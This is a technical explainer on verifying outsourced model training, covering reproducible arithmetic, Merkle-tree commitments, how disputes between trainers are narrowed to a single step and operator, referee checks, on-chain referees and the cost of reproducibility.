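On the A100, the emulator matched every value it was compared with, including 71 million inside an attention block and a full pass through the model's 36 layers. There is less evidence for the H100, L40 and L40S, for which the published tables cover only the feed-forward blocks. In these tests, the emulator always matched kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library for matrix multiplication, but not always those from cuBLAS, which PyTorch normally uses. On the H100, 37.9 percent of the values in one multiplication differed for an input of 100 tokens, because cuBLAS had switched to a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not decoded. The differences disappeared at 250 tokens.

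Neither emulator covers training. Cankaya explicitly excludes it because the backward pass and gradient exchange introduce new kernels. Some of these kernels, including parts of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel for Hopper, add contributions in the order they arrive. An emulator can copy any fixed order, but it can't reproduce an unrecorded order that depended on timing. Trainers would have to switch to the existing deterministic versions of those kernels, and somebody would then have to reverse-engineer them.

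Speed is the other obstacle. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, *Hawkeye* takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. If Open-1B had used BF16 on tensor cores, emulating one large multiplication from a feed-forward block would take a little over two minutes, which is fast enough for a referee checking a single operator. At the same speed, emulating all the multiplications in one training step would take about five months. *Hawkeye* could be optimized, but Cankaya expects emulation to take at least ten times as much processor time as the plain arithmetic.

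Emulation therefore seems best suited to the referee. It does not help two trainers with different GPUs, because each would get the correct result for its own chip, and the referee could confirm both. The client would still have to name one GPU as the standard, and a trainer with any other chip would have to emulate the standard GPU for the whole run. A complete emulator would let the referee check the run without owning that GPU, even long after Nvidia has stopped making it.

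### How the methods compare

Among these methods for trainers with mixed hardware, only RepOps has been used in a full-scale training run. If all the trainers can rent the same GPU, fixing the GPU and the software is probably faster. An emulator for the backward pass would remove one of that approach's main weaknesses.

| Method | Who does the extra work | Chips | Precision | Tested on | What the parties must record |
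|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Trainers and checkers | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM processors | FP32, BF16, int8 | Training (1.61 billion parameters) and inference | The specification, including the software version |
| One GPU model with fixed software | Almost nobody | One tested product or group of products | Any that the software supports | Inference by Cankaya; training through Nvidia's deterministic mode | GPU model, software versions, batch size and cluster layout |
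| Srivastava and colleagues | Trainer and auditor | A40, Titan Xp, RTX 2080 Ti | FP64 rounded to FP32 | Training on one GPU (up to 117 million parameters) | Rounding decisions, 18 to 105 MB per small step when packed |
| *Hawkeye* | Checker | Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs | FP16, BF16, FP8 | Single matrix multiplications | GPU model and the kernel's order of addition |
| Cankaya | Checker | A100; partly H100, L40 and L40S | BF16 | Inference (4 billion parameters) | GPU model, weights, software versions, division among GPUs and batch size of each pass |

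## Committing to the run and finding the first disagreement

Once honest trainers can get identical bits, a difference between two results means that at least one trainer cheated or made an error. Verde looks for the error by finding the first training step on which the trainers disagree (phase 1), then the operator within that step on which they disagree (phase 2). The referee compares only hashes in both phases, so each trainer must first hash its work, which commits it to one account of the run.

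### What a trainer hashes

Verde treats a training step as one long list of operators, from the forward pass to the optimizer update. The list also includes nodes that load the training examples, the weights and the optimizer state. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, an earlier system called Agatha already searched a sorted list of operators for running trained models.

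The trainer writes a record for every node in the list. Take the last multiplication in one of Open-1B's feed-forward blocks, for a micro-batch of 16,384 tokens:

| Field of the record | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Input nodes | The activation function before it and the node that loads the weight matrix |
| Output nodes | The addition that follows |
| Operator and attributes | Matrix multiplication, with its settings |
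| Input tensor hashes | One for the 16,384 × 5,632 activations, one for the 5,632 × 2,048 weights |
| Output tensor hashes | One for the 16,384 × 2,048 result |

At two bytes per number, the three tensors take up about 275 megabytes. The record contains only their 32-byte hashes and some labels, so it takes up a few hundred bytes.

With these hashes, the referee can later check this one multiplication without running anything that came before it. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) used a similar idea to check computations over the Bitcoin blockchain. Its servers log every function call and its return value. To check one function, a client can then look up the results of that function's calls instead of running them.

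The trainer hashes each record and uses these node hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose root is the trainer's commitment to the whole step. The root also commits the trainer to the resulting checkpoint, because the records of the optimizer update contain the hashes of the new weights and optimizer state.

Two trainers with identical tensors get identical hashes only if they feed the bytes into the hash function in the same order. For example, the step hash that Donaghy and colleagues used for Open-1B covers each GPU's share of the weights separately. A trainer who divided the weights differently would have to rearrange them into the original shares before hashing.

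### One commitment for both phases

If trainers committed only to a hash of the new weights and optimizer state, trainer B could commit to a poisoned checkpoint in phase 1 and then send the node hashes of an honest run in phase 2, which would match trainer A's. The referee would know that the two trainers' results for the step differ but would have no operator to examine.

Verde prevents this by using the same commitment in both phases. When a trainer sends its list of node hashes in phase 2, the referee rebuilds the Merkle root from the list and compares it with the commitment from phase 1. B's honest-looking list produces A's root instead of B's, so the referee rejects it. B can only send the list it committed to. Since A and B have different roots, their lists must differ somewhere.

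This protection requires a lot of hashing. Arun and colleagues measured hashing times for the weights and optimizer state, but the full commitment covers every tensor that passes between operators. In one main step of Open-1B, the multiplication in the table above runs once in each of 24 layers for each of 288 micro-batches. Its outputs alone would total about 464 gigabytes, although 48 GPUs would share the hashing. A trainer will therefore want to build the full tree for as few steps as possible.

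### Phase 1: finding the training step

If both trainers had a commitment for every step, the referee could simply compare the two lists. For Open-1B's 80,957 steps, each list would take up only 2.6 megabytes. To avoid the hashing needed to produce such a list, Arun and colleagues have the trainers log checkpoints at a few steps first and add more only where they disagree:

1. During training, each trainer divides the run into N equal stretches and saves a checkpoint at the end of each.
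2. After training, each trainer sends its commitment to the final checkpoint. If the two match, there is no dispute.
3. If they differ, each trainer sends its commitments to all N checkpoints.
4. The referee reads both lists from the beginning and tells the trainers where they first differ. The disputed stretch runs from the last matching checkpoint to the first different one.
5. Each trainer loads the last matching checkpoint, runs the disputed stretch again and saves up to N new checkpoints within it.
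6. The parties repeat moves 3 to 5 until the disputed stretch is a single step.

Each new list must begin and end with the commitments the trainer already gave for that stretch of training. B therefore can't commit to a poisoned checkpoint in one round and replace it with a clean one in the next.

The original binary search in *Refereed delegation of computation* sends less data but takes more rounds. It would need five questions for 20 checkpoints, or seven for 100. Because a list of 100 hashes takes up only 3.2 kilobytes, Arun and colleagues send the whole list at once to avoid waiting for several replies.

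### Storage against repeated work

Saving more checkpoints during training leaves less to repeat in a dispute. The first disputed stretch is 1/N of the run, the next is 1/N of that stretch, and so on. Call the total share S:

S = 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ...

Multiplying both sides by N gives the same series with a 1 in front:

N × S = 1 + S, so S = 1/(N − 1)

S is an upper limit, apart from small effects of rounding the stretches to whole steps, because a real search stops at a single step. S is 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, for N = 20 and 1/99, or about 1 percent, for N = 100.

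The table shows what this means for a run as long as Open-1B's 27.8 days. The storage figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters in FP32:

| Checkpoints per level (N) | Share of the run to repeat | Time to repeat it | Storage, weights only | Storage with Adam's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 27.8 days | 64 GB | 192 GB |
| 20 | 5.3% | 35 hours | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.7 hours | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

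The first row shows another drawback of halving. A trainer who saved only the middle and the end of each stretch would repeat half the run, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to almost the whole run.

Arun and colleagues give storage figures only for the weights: a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100. To resume training with Adam, a trainer must also store two extra values for each weight, which triples the storage. The trainer pays for this storage in every run but repeats work only if there is a dispute. A trainer who expects no disputes will prefer a small N, while a client who wants quick answers in a dispute will prefer a large one, so they should agree on N in advance.

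Trainers can also save hashes more often than checkpoints, because hashes take up almost no space. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues hashed the state after every step but kept a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. With hashes like these, two trainers could find the disputed step immediately. Each would then repeat at most 99 steps to recover the state just before that step, which would take about 46 minutes at the run's usual speed.

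Blockchain developers face a similar choice. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), which presents a protocol for settling disputes about computations on a blockchain, explains that hashing the state takes far longer than executing one instruction. Earlier protocols therefore hashed it only after many instructions and needed several levels to settle a dispute. A training step involves much more work than an instruction. Open-1B's hash took about 6 seconds in a 28-second step, which is noticeable but feasible. The hash covered only the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients, so it could lead a referee to the right step but would not commit the trainer to the operators within it.

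Gensyn describes a version of Verde in which the trainer commits to every operator in the run in advance. The trainer builds the full operator tree for each step, then joins the roots of these trees in a larger Merkle tree, so that a single hash covers the whole run. This makes disputes simpler, but for a run like Open-1B's it would mean hashing the tensors of all 80,957 steps. The method is more practical for short jobs. Gensyn has deployed Verde in Judge, a system for verifying evaluations by AI models, which take far less computation than training a model.

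### Phase 2: finding the operator

Some methods stop once they have found the disputed part of the run. In the audit designed by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor walks down a Merkle tree of checkpoint hashes until it finds a checkpoint that matches the trainer's followed immediately by one that doesn't. A judge can then settle the dispute by running the training between them. This works if the judge has enough computing power, which Srivastava and colleagues suggest might mean enough for one epoch (one pass through the training data). Verde assumes a weaker referee, who may be unable to run even a single training step.

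In phase 2, each trainer runs the disputed step again from the agreed checkpoint and sends the hashes of all its node records, in the agreed order. The referee checks each list against the trainer's commitment and finds the first position where the lists differ. Both trainers then *open* the node at that position by sending the full record that was hashed. The referee can check that each record produces the hash already in that trainer's list.

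The referee now has two short records of this node, one from each trainer, that differ in at least one field. All earlier records match, so any earlier operator that feeds into this node has the same recorded output for both trainers. The referee can settle the dispute by examining this node, and must rerun the operator only if the trainers agree on its inputs but give different outputs.

The trainers could also search the tree without sending the complete list. They would send the two hashes just below the root, then the two below whichever one differs, and so on down to a leaf. Gensyn's account of the deployed version describes this kind of binary search for both steps and operators. If both hashes differ, the referee should follow the left one, as in *Dave*, to reach the first difference. A trainer can't misdirect the search with inconsistent answers, because every answer has to fit the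 root. For 2,000 operators, the search would take 11 rounds, while sending the whole 64-kilobyte list would take one.

### A worked dispute

The following dispute is hypothetical, since Gensyn trained Open-1B without a rival trainer and the run's published hashes don't cover individual operators. It uses the run's dimensions to show how the search would work on a real job.

Suppose that trainers A and B both carry out the Open-1B recipe on clusters like the original. A is honest. At step 50,000, B replaces the text in one window with text that plants a backdoor. The final checkpoints differ, and the referee starts phase 1 with N = 20:

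| Round | Each trainer first repeats | Commitments each sends | Last step with matching commitments | First listed step with different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 20 | 48,576 | 52,624 |
| 2 | 4,048 steps | 20 | 49,997 | 50,200 |
| 3 | 203 steps | 19 | 49,997 | 50,008 |
| 4 | 11 steps | 11 | 49,999 | 50,000 |

After four rounds, the referee knows that the trainers first disagreed at step 50,000. Each trainer has repeated 4,262 steps, or 5.3 percent of the run. At 28 seconds per step, repeating them takes about 33 hours. Repeated halving would have taken 17 rounds.

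With N = 100, the stretches would shrink from 810 steps to nine and then to one, so the search would take three rounds. Each trainer would repeat 819 steps, in about 6.4 hours. Verde also allows a different number of checkpoints at each level, which can save storage. With 100 checkpoints at the first level and 29 at the second, the search would still take three rounds, and each trainer would repeat 838 steps. The number of checkpoints at the first level matters most because it determines the length of the longest stretch the trainers repeat.

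Step 50,000 contains 288 micro-batches, each with its own forward and backward pass. The 2025 version of Verde goes directly from the step to the operator because Arun and colleagues designed it for trainers with one GPU. For a cluster, it makes sense to add a level in between. The trainers can arrange the leaves of the step's Merkle tree to give each micro-batch's records their own branch. One more branch holds the operators that sum the gradients and update the weights. The trainers first send the roots of these 289 branches, about 9 kilobytes in total.

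Suppose B changed window 500 of the step's 1,152 windows, counting from 0. Open-1B's rule assigns this window to GPU 20, the remainder when 500 is divided by 48. It is the eleventh window on that GPU, so if the GPU takes its windows in groups of four, it belongs to the third micro-batch. The 20 GPUs before it have six micro-batches each, which makes this the 123rd branch in the list. The 123rd root is the first that doesn't match. The last branch also differs, because B's altered gradient changes the total, but the referee follows the earliest difference.

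If each micro-batch involves 2,000 operators, each trainer sends 2,000 node hashes for the disputed micro-batch. Without the extra level, it would send 576,000 hashes, or about 18 megabytes, for the micro-batches alone. That is still manageable, but the extra level also saves computation. If the trainers kept the branch roots from phase 1, each rebuilds the records of only one micro-batch, which takes one GPU a few seconds plus the time for hashing.

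B can't avoid making a false record, but where it first appears depends on how B tried to hide the change. If B recorded the altered text, the trainers' records first differ at the node that loads the tokens, and the referee can compare the tokens with the client's data. B could hide the change more carefully by recording the correct tokens but computing with the altered ones. The first difference would then be at the embedding lookup, the operator that replaces each token with a row of 2,048 numbers. Both records would show the same inputs, but B's output would not follow from them.

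Up to this point, each trainer has sent the referee about 75 kilobytes of hashes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

### When a trainer can't repeat its own work

Even an honest trainer can lose a dispute if it didn't save everything it needs to repeat part of the training exactly. A trainer that kept the weights but deleted Adam's state would have to start again from the beginning. Saving the optimizer state at lower precision than the optimizer uses would cause a mismatch when the trainer repeats those steps.

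The trainer also has to save its position in the data stream and any counters that affect later steps. Open-1B, for example, skips five updates after a very large gradient, so a trainer who resumes during such a pause needs to know how many updates are still to be skipped. None of Open-1B's saved checkpoints falls within either of its two pauses, so the run's own restarts from them could not have exposed a missing counter. The last round of phase 1, however, involves a checkpoint after every step, so a dispute near a pause could expose the problem.

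The trainer must also keep the exact software version it used and, if it uses the method of Srivastava and colleagues, its log of rounding decisions.

Saved checkpoints can become corrupted. The trainer can detect this by hashing a checkpoint before using it and comparing the result with the original hash. If the checkpoint is damaged, the trainer can go back to the previous one and repeat a longer stretch of training. The client should allow time for this, and the contract should specify how long trainers must keep their checkpoints after they deliver the model.

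The trainer also needs access to enough hardware. If it rented 48 GPUs for a month and then gave them up, it may be unable to repeat 4,048 steps quickly.

### When a trainer stops answering

A dishonest trainer may stop replying when the search gets close to the false step. Srivastava and colleagues treat a trainer who doesn't provide a requested hash within a set time as having failed the audit. Any protocol of this kind needs such a rule, because otherwise the trainer could delay the client's model indefinitely.

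The time limit has to be long enough for an honest trainer to do the work. In the example with N = 20, the trainers already have their hashes for the first round, but they need about 31 hours to repeat the stretch for the second round, 95 minutes for the third and 5 minutes for the fourth. A one-hour limit on every reply would eliminate the honest trainer, and a two-day limit would allow unnecessary delay in most rounds. The client could base the limits on the speed of the original run. A trainer who finished the run in 28 days should be able to repeat a twentieth of it in about a day and a half.

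If the referee is a program on a blockchain, the trainers also need time for their messages to reach it, because an attacker with enough influence over the blockchain can keep an honest party's replies off it for a while. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the major optimistic rollups allow roughly seven days for this reason.

Allowing a full week for every reply would make a dispute with many rounds last for months. Nehab and colleagues describe a better method, based on chess clocks, in which each side gets a total amount of time for the match and its clock runs only when it is its turn to reply. An honest trainer can then spend most of its time on the longest stretch without losing the dispute because of one serious delay. In Verde both trainers repeat the same stretch at the same time, so both clocks would run until each had replied.

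### When faulty hardware looks like fraud

Now suppose B is honest, but a memory error flips one bit on one of its GPUs at step 50,000. The error changes every later checkpoint, so B delivers a different model than A. The client can't tell from the model whether B cheated.

In the second round, B loads the checkpoint from step 48,576 and repeats the disputed steps. This time the memory error doesn't occur, and B gets the same results as A through step 52,624, where it had previously committed to a different checkpoint. B therefore can't send a list that ends with its own earlier commitment, so it discovers its error before the referee has found the step where it happened.

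The published protocol doesn't let a trainer withdraw a result at this point. A client could add this option and make the penalty for an early admission smaller than the penalty for losing the dispute, which would save both trainers the remaining work. But cheating trainers could then avoid the full penalty by admitting early, so the smaller penalty would still have to be large enough to discourage cheating.

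A permanent fault is harder for the trainer to notice. If one of B's GPUs always makes the same mistake in a certain multiplication, B will get the same wrong result when it repeats the step and will defend it in good faith until the referee checks the operator. The referee can prove that the result is wrong but not that B intended to deceive anyone.

Trainers can look for such errors by repeating some steps on different GPUs before they deliver the model. The hash comparisons after Open-1B's restarts provided a similar check. But a single bit can flip at any step, so repeating part of a run may miss it.

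### More than two trainers

A client with several trainers can settle their disagreements in pairs. Van den Hooff and colleagues describe the simplest method, in which the client compares two servers, drops the one that made a mistake and continues with the other. Arun and colleagues also suggest a knockout tournament. Nehab and colleagues describe a third possibility, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had proposed, in which every trainer disputes every conflicting result at the same time. With eight trainers and eight different results, the methods compare as follows:

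| Method | Total disputes | Successive rounds of disputes | Most disputes for an honest trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair after another | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| All pairs at once | 28 | 1 | 7, all at once |

For training, the knockout tournament seems the best compromise. At N = 20, three disputes would make an honest trainer repeat up to 16 percent of the run, while seven could make it repeat 37 percent. The real figure may be lower, because an honest trainer sends the same hashes to every opponent and can reuse them if two disputes fall within the same stretch of the run. All eight trainers can also send their first list of commitments together, since they saved those checkpoints during the original run.

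Arun and colleagues treat trainers that return the same final result as one. This saves work, but it needs a safeguard against what Nehab and colleagues call a false flag attack. Suppose trainers A and F return the correct model, D returns a wrong one, and F is secretly working with D. If the referee picks F to defend the shared result, F can lose to D on purpose by sending a false intermediate hash. If the referee then eliminates A along with F, it accepts D's model even though A was honest.

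The simplest safeguard is to count a lost dispute only against the trainer who lost it. A can then defend the same result itself. This may require more disputes, but it preserves the guarantee.

Another solution is for each trainer to commit to its complete history before any dispute begins. Nehab and colleagues do this with a Merkle tree of every state in the computation, and Gensyn's tree of all training steps has the same effect. If A and F have the same root, they have made the same claim about every operator. F can't lose on purpose by giving a false answer, because the answer would not match the root. F could still refuse to reply, so the referee should accept a valid reply from either A or F.

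Committing to only 20 checkpoints doesn't provide this protection. Even if A and F sent identical lists in the first round, F could invent false checkpoints in the second, because its earlier commitments don't cover the steps in between. A client using Verde's multi-level search should therefore let every trainer defend its own result.

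## How the referee decides who is right

After the trainers open the first record on which they differ, the referee has to find out whose version is false. Arun and colleagues distinguish three cases, in which the trainers disagree about the graph, an input or the output.

Suppose the client's graph multiplies a weight by the result of an earlier node. The weight is 2 and the earlier result is 3, so trainer A, who is honest, records 2 × 3 = 6. (A real record contains hashes of large tensors instead of these numbers.) Trainer B could send any of these false records:

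| B's record | What differs | What the referee consults | What it finds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | The operator | The client's graph | A multiplication |
| 5 × 3 = 15 | The weight | The starting checkpoint | A weight of 2 |
| 2 × 4 = 8 | The earlier result | The earlier node's record | A result of 3 |
| 2 × 3 = 7 | The output | Its own calculation | 6 |

The referee has to check the inputs before the output. The arithmetic in 2 × 4 = 8 is correct, so a referee who only ran the operator on each trainer's inputs would find nothing wrong with either record.

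### A difference in the graph

If the records show different operators, settings or connections, the referee compares them with the client's specification. For example, most of Open-1B's attention layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, but every fifth layer and the final layer attend to all the preceding text. A trainer could save some computation by using the short window in every layer. Its record would then show the wrong setting at the first node that should use full-length attention, and the referee could detect this without receiving any tensors.

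### A difference in an input

When the disputed input comes from an earlier node in the same step, the referee asks for that node's record. Either trainer can send it, because both have already given the same hash for it. The record contains the hash of the node's output, and a trainer whose input hash doesn't match that output hash loses. The earlier node may be thousands of places earlier in the list, because the backward pass reuses tensors from the forward pass, but the referee still needs only one more record.

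A weight or optimizer value comes from the starting checkpoint, whose Merkle root both trainers accept. The referee asks each trainer to prove that its version of the value is in the checkpoint's Merkle tree. For a step with 576,000 records, as in the worked dispute above, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Arun and colleagues state that only the honest trainer can produce this proof, which is true only if the referee also checks the value's position in the tree. Otherwise B could use layer 7's weights in layer 8 and still prove that the checkpoint contains them.

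The referee can check training data the same way if the client builds a Merkle tree over the data before the run. Open-1B's 400 billion tokens make about 98 million windows, so 27 hashes would be enough to prove the contents of any one window. Without such a tree, the referee would have to reconstruct the data stream up to the disputed batch.

### A difference in the output

In the last case, the trainers agree on the operator and its inputs but give different outputs. B may have computed a multiplication at lower precision to save time. The referee gets the input tensors from either trainer and hashes them to check that they match the records. It then runs the operator, hashes the result and compares this hash with the two claims.

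### Why the honest trainer wins

A followed the instructions, so all of A's records are correct. B's records before the disputed node are identical to A's, so the referee can rely on them without rerunning anything. We still need to show that A's record of the disputed node passes every check and B's fails at least one.

Suppose B's record passed all of them:

- Its operator and connections would match the client's graph, and so would A's. This step assumes an agreed specification that allows only one graph.
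- Its inputs would match the starting checkpoint, the data or the earlier records, and so would A's. This assumes a collision-resistant hash function, since otherwise B could find a different tensor with the same hash.
- Its output would match the referee's own result, and so would A's. This assumes that the referee can obtain the inputs and that its arithmetic gives the same bits as an honest trainer's.

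If B passed every check, its record would be identical to A's. But the referee is looking at this node because the two records differ, so B must fail a check.

B can't prevent a ruling by withholding the input tensors, because A rebuilt them during the search and can send them. The assumption about arithmetic is easier to break. If the referee has an old version of the software, B could deliberately run one operator with that version. Even if the outputs differed only in the last bit, the referee would reproduce B's and rule against A. If the referee's result matches neither trainer's, the referee should check its own software and hardware before punishing both.

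### How much work is left for the referee

Arun and colleagues estimate that one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources of a full step. Open-1B's dimensions allow a rough test of this estimate. Training on one micro-batch of 16,384 tokens takes about 66 trillion multiplications, excluding those for attention scores. The last matrix multiplication in a feed-forward block accounts for 189 billion of them, or 1/350 of the total. The output layer, which computes a score for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries, accounts for 4.3 trillion, or 1/15 of the total.

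The estimate therefore holds for an ordinary layer but not for the output layer. Arun and colleagues say the largest operator in most transformers is the multiplication of queries and keys in attention, but Open-1B's output layer takes about 30 times as many multiplications. Even the output layer is only about 1/4,400 of a whole step on the cluster, which consists of 288 micro-batches.

Memory use follows a similar pattern. At two bytes per number, the feed-forward multiplication involves 275 megabytes of data, compared with more than 22 gigabytes for the model's weights, gradients and optimizer state. The output layer involves nearly 5 gigabytes, mostly scores. The referee can compute the scores for a few tokens at a time and hash them as it goes, so it doesn't have to hold them all at once. Donaghy and colleagues also compute the scores and the loss in chunks during training.

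### Splitting an operator into smaller pieces

The referee can also avoid most of the calculation. Arun and colleagues suggest splitting a large operator into smaller ones and continuing the search among them. A matrix product splits easily, because each number in the result depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. If the trainers' results differ, the referee needs to recompute only one of the numbers on which they disagree.

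In FP32, the savings look like this:

| What the referee recomputes | Inputs | Output | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward product, whole micro-batch | 415 MB | 134 MB | 189 billion |
| Output layer, whole micro-batch | 1.2 GB | 8.4 GB | 4.3 trillion |
| Output layer, one token | 1.05 GB | 513 KB | 263 million |
| Output layer, one number | 16 KB | 4 bytes | 2,048 |

The weights make up 46 megabytes of the inputs in the first row and 1.05 gigabytes in the second. Handling one token at a time barely reduces the inputs, because processing each token requires the whole weight matrix. Computing a single output number requires only two vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

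The referee must still check that these vectors belong to the agreed tensors. Verde's published record has one hash per tensor. If that is an ordinary hash of all the bytes, the referee would have to download the entire tensor to check any part of it, which here means 1.2 gigabytes to verify 16 kilobytes. The trainers should instead use the root of a Merkle tree over the tensor's parts. With one leaf per row of the first matrix and one per column of the second, the referee would need 14 and 17 hashes to check the two vectors, less than a kilobyte in total. The output tensors need Merkle trees too, so that the referee can find a number on which the trainers differ.

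The backward pass complicates this because it uses some of the same tensors by column, and a tree over rows doesn't help a referee who needs a column. The trainers could build two trees, or use small square blocks as leaves. With blocks of 64 by 64 numbers, the referee would receive about half a megabyte instead of 8 kilobytes to get a row of 2,048 numbers, but it could get a column just as easily.

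Some operators don't split by output. The sum of squares used to clip Open-1B's gradient, for example, reduces 1.61 billion numbers to one. Here the trainers would have to supply running totals. If they recorded one after every 40,000 numbers, each trainer would send about 40,000 totals, or 160 kilobytes, and the referee would recompute the sum only between the last total that matches and the first that doesn't.

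### Who can be the referee

The client is the obvious choice of referee, and an ordinary computer can settle even an output-layer dispute. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes the client as a "modest referee" in the company's system for verifying evaluations. However, a client may want to rule against an honest trainer to avoid paying. Trainers can protect themselves by keeping the signed records, proofs and disputed tensors, so that anyone with the right software can repeat the ruling.

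A neutral party would have less reason to cheat, but both sides would have to trust it. Arun and colleagues also suggest a jury of verifiers. Its members would need to rerun only one operator, but if they decide by vote, most of them must be honest, an assumption that refereed delegation otherwise avoids.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, removes the need to trust any single referee. But it can do very little computation, because every node in the network repeats its work. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. In *Agatha*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of integers would take over 3 billion gas, while a whole block could hold only 15 million. At that rate, Open-1B's feed-forward multiplication would fill about 38,000 blocks.

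Ethereum's virtual machine also has no floating-point instructions. Arun and colleagues mention this obstacle and leave an on-chain referee for Verde to future work.

### Agatha's smart contract

Agatha had already overcome that obstacle in 2021, for running trained models. Its contract does 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with integer instructions, following the IEEE 754 standard. It supports 18 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or converting one to an integer.

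In Agatha, a submitter runs the model and posts a hash of the result. Anyone who disagrees can challenge it, and the two parties then search for the first operator on which they differ. These steps resemble Verde's second phase. Agatha then breaks that operator into basic operations and searches again, so the contract has to settle only one basic operation.

Zheng and colleagues use two Merkle trees, one for the agreed list of operations and one for their inputs. Suppose the disputed operator computes 1 × 5 + 2 × 6. The operations are 1 × 5, 2 × 6, and the addition of their results. If the submitter claims 5 + 13, the two parties' records first differ at the addition, where the challenger has 12 instead of 13. The submitter must then show where the 13 came from. In the tree of operations, that input comes from 2 × 6, so the contract calculates 12 and the submitter loses. Verde would find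 the error one operation earlier, because its records also contain outputs.

Searching in two phases saves a great deal of memory because the parties expand only the disputed operator into basic operations. VGG16, an image-recognition network, has 186 operators but 30 billion basic operations, and a single list of those would take up over 600 gigabytes. A full dispute cost at most about 1.8 million gas, as much as 86 simple transfers of Ethereum's currency. Almost all of that gas went to the search rather than the final arithmetic.

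Zheng and colleagues use integers for the most compute-intensive operators and fix the order of the remaining floating-point sums so that different processors get matching results. The method added an average of 3 percent to the running time of three image-recognition networks, though the baseline also used integer versions.

Verde extends the method to training by adding the search across training steps, the backward pass and the optimizer. It also lets the referee trace a disputed weight back to the previous checkpoint. Gensyn argues that Agatha's arithmetic does not work for training because fixed-point numbers cover too narrow a range. Open-1B has since weakened this objection, because its training combines integers and floating point much as Agatha does.

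### Later on-chain referees

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) narrows the search to a single processor instruction. It compiles the model's program for MIPS, a simple type of processor that a smart contract can simulate. A software library first converts any floating-point operations into integer instructions, so the contract never has to execute floating-point operations itself.

The processor's memory is a Merkle tree with 32-byte leaves, each of which can hold eight FP32 numbers. To check an instruction that reads from memory, the contract needs only the relevant leaf and a path of 27 hashes. The tree covers 4 gigabytes, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama model that Conway and colleagues use as an example takes up about 26 gigabytes. They therefore add earlier search phases that run at nearly normal speed, and load data into the imitation processor only as needed.

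In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), compute providers use their ordinary GPU kernels, and the system accepts small differences between their results instead of requiring exact arithmetic. A contract on an Ethereum test network manages the search, which took 11 to 13 rounds and about 2 million gas for each of four models. Once the search has narrowed to one operator, either the provider proves that its output is within the worst possible rounding error, or a committee, rather than the contract, reruns the operator and votes on whether the output is within a tighter range based on measurements from four types of GPU.

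The proof is the weaker check. When Yao and colleagues attacked their own system, they could change the output of the language model Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4 percent of attempts while staying within the worst-case limits. No attack succeeded against the tighter range, but enforcing that range requires an honest majority on the committee. Zheng and colleagues had earlier rejected tolerances because the error in some operations has no useful limit. For example, a tiny change in a number close to zero can greatly change its reciprocal.

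Yao and colleagues propose extending their method to training by searching the training steps first. But two honest runs drift apart, so a challenger would have to restart each step from the provider's checkpoint instead of comparing two independent runs. A dishonest provider could also use the permitted error at each of thousands of steps. The published attacks cover only inference.

### What a contract for Verde would need

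As it stands, Agatha's contract could not referee a RepOps run. It keeps subnormal numbers, while RepOps replaces them with zero, so the contract could rule against an honest trainer. It rounds after each multiplication and each addition, which suits Open-1B but not the fused instructions in recent versions of REE. It also lacks BF16, the format of Open-1B's weights. Fixing these problems is manageable, but Gensyn would have to publish the exact rules of its proprietary library so that others could check the contract.

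A dispute over Open-1B's output layer could then come down to one multiplication and one addition. The trainers would first use the Merkle trees of their output tensors to find one number on which they differ. That number is a sum of 2,048 products, so each trainer would commit to its 2,048 running totals, and 11 more questions would be enough to find the first total on which they differ. The contract would compute that total itself from the previous total and the two numbers to multiply, after receiving proofs that those two numbers belong to the agreed tensors.

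## What reproducibility and duplication cost

Settling a dispute takes little computation. The client pays far more for the training itself, because at least two trainers have to do the whole job and reproducible kernels slow each of them down. The slowdown depends on the model, the chip and, above all, the baseline software. In 2025, Gensyn measured a 67 percent overhead for training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In 2026, reproducible training of Open-1B took five to twelve times as long as its baseline, which was much faster than the one used in 2025.

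### The 2025 measurements

Arun and colleagues timed RepOps against PyTorch with cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural-network operators. Both sides used FP32 on a single GPU. For training, they tried batches of two to eight examples and reported the worst overhead they found:

| Model | GPU | Overhead in training | Overhead in running the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 258% | 74% |
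| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 84% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 218% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 58% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 126% (LoRA only) | 98% |

A job with 67 percent overhead takes 1.67 times as long, and one with 374 percent overhead takes 4.74 times as long. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning only a small add-on to the model.

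Arun and colleagues put the overhead for the 1-billion-parameter Llama at around 60 percent, but this holds only on the A100. They attribute the difference between the A100 and the T4 to memory. In FP32, the weights, gradients and Adam state of a billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory a T4 has. The software presumably had to keep moving data on and off the card, and RepOps handled this worse than PyTorch.

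The problem with DistilBERT, a small language model, is instead that its matrices are small and that Gensyn had not tried to speed up several operators it uses but Llama doesn't, such as LayerNorm and GELU.

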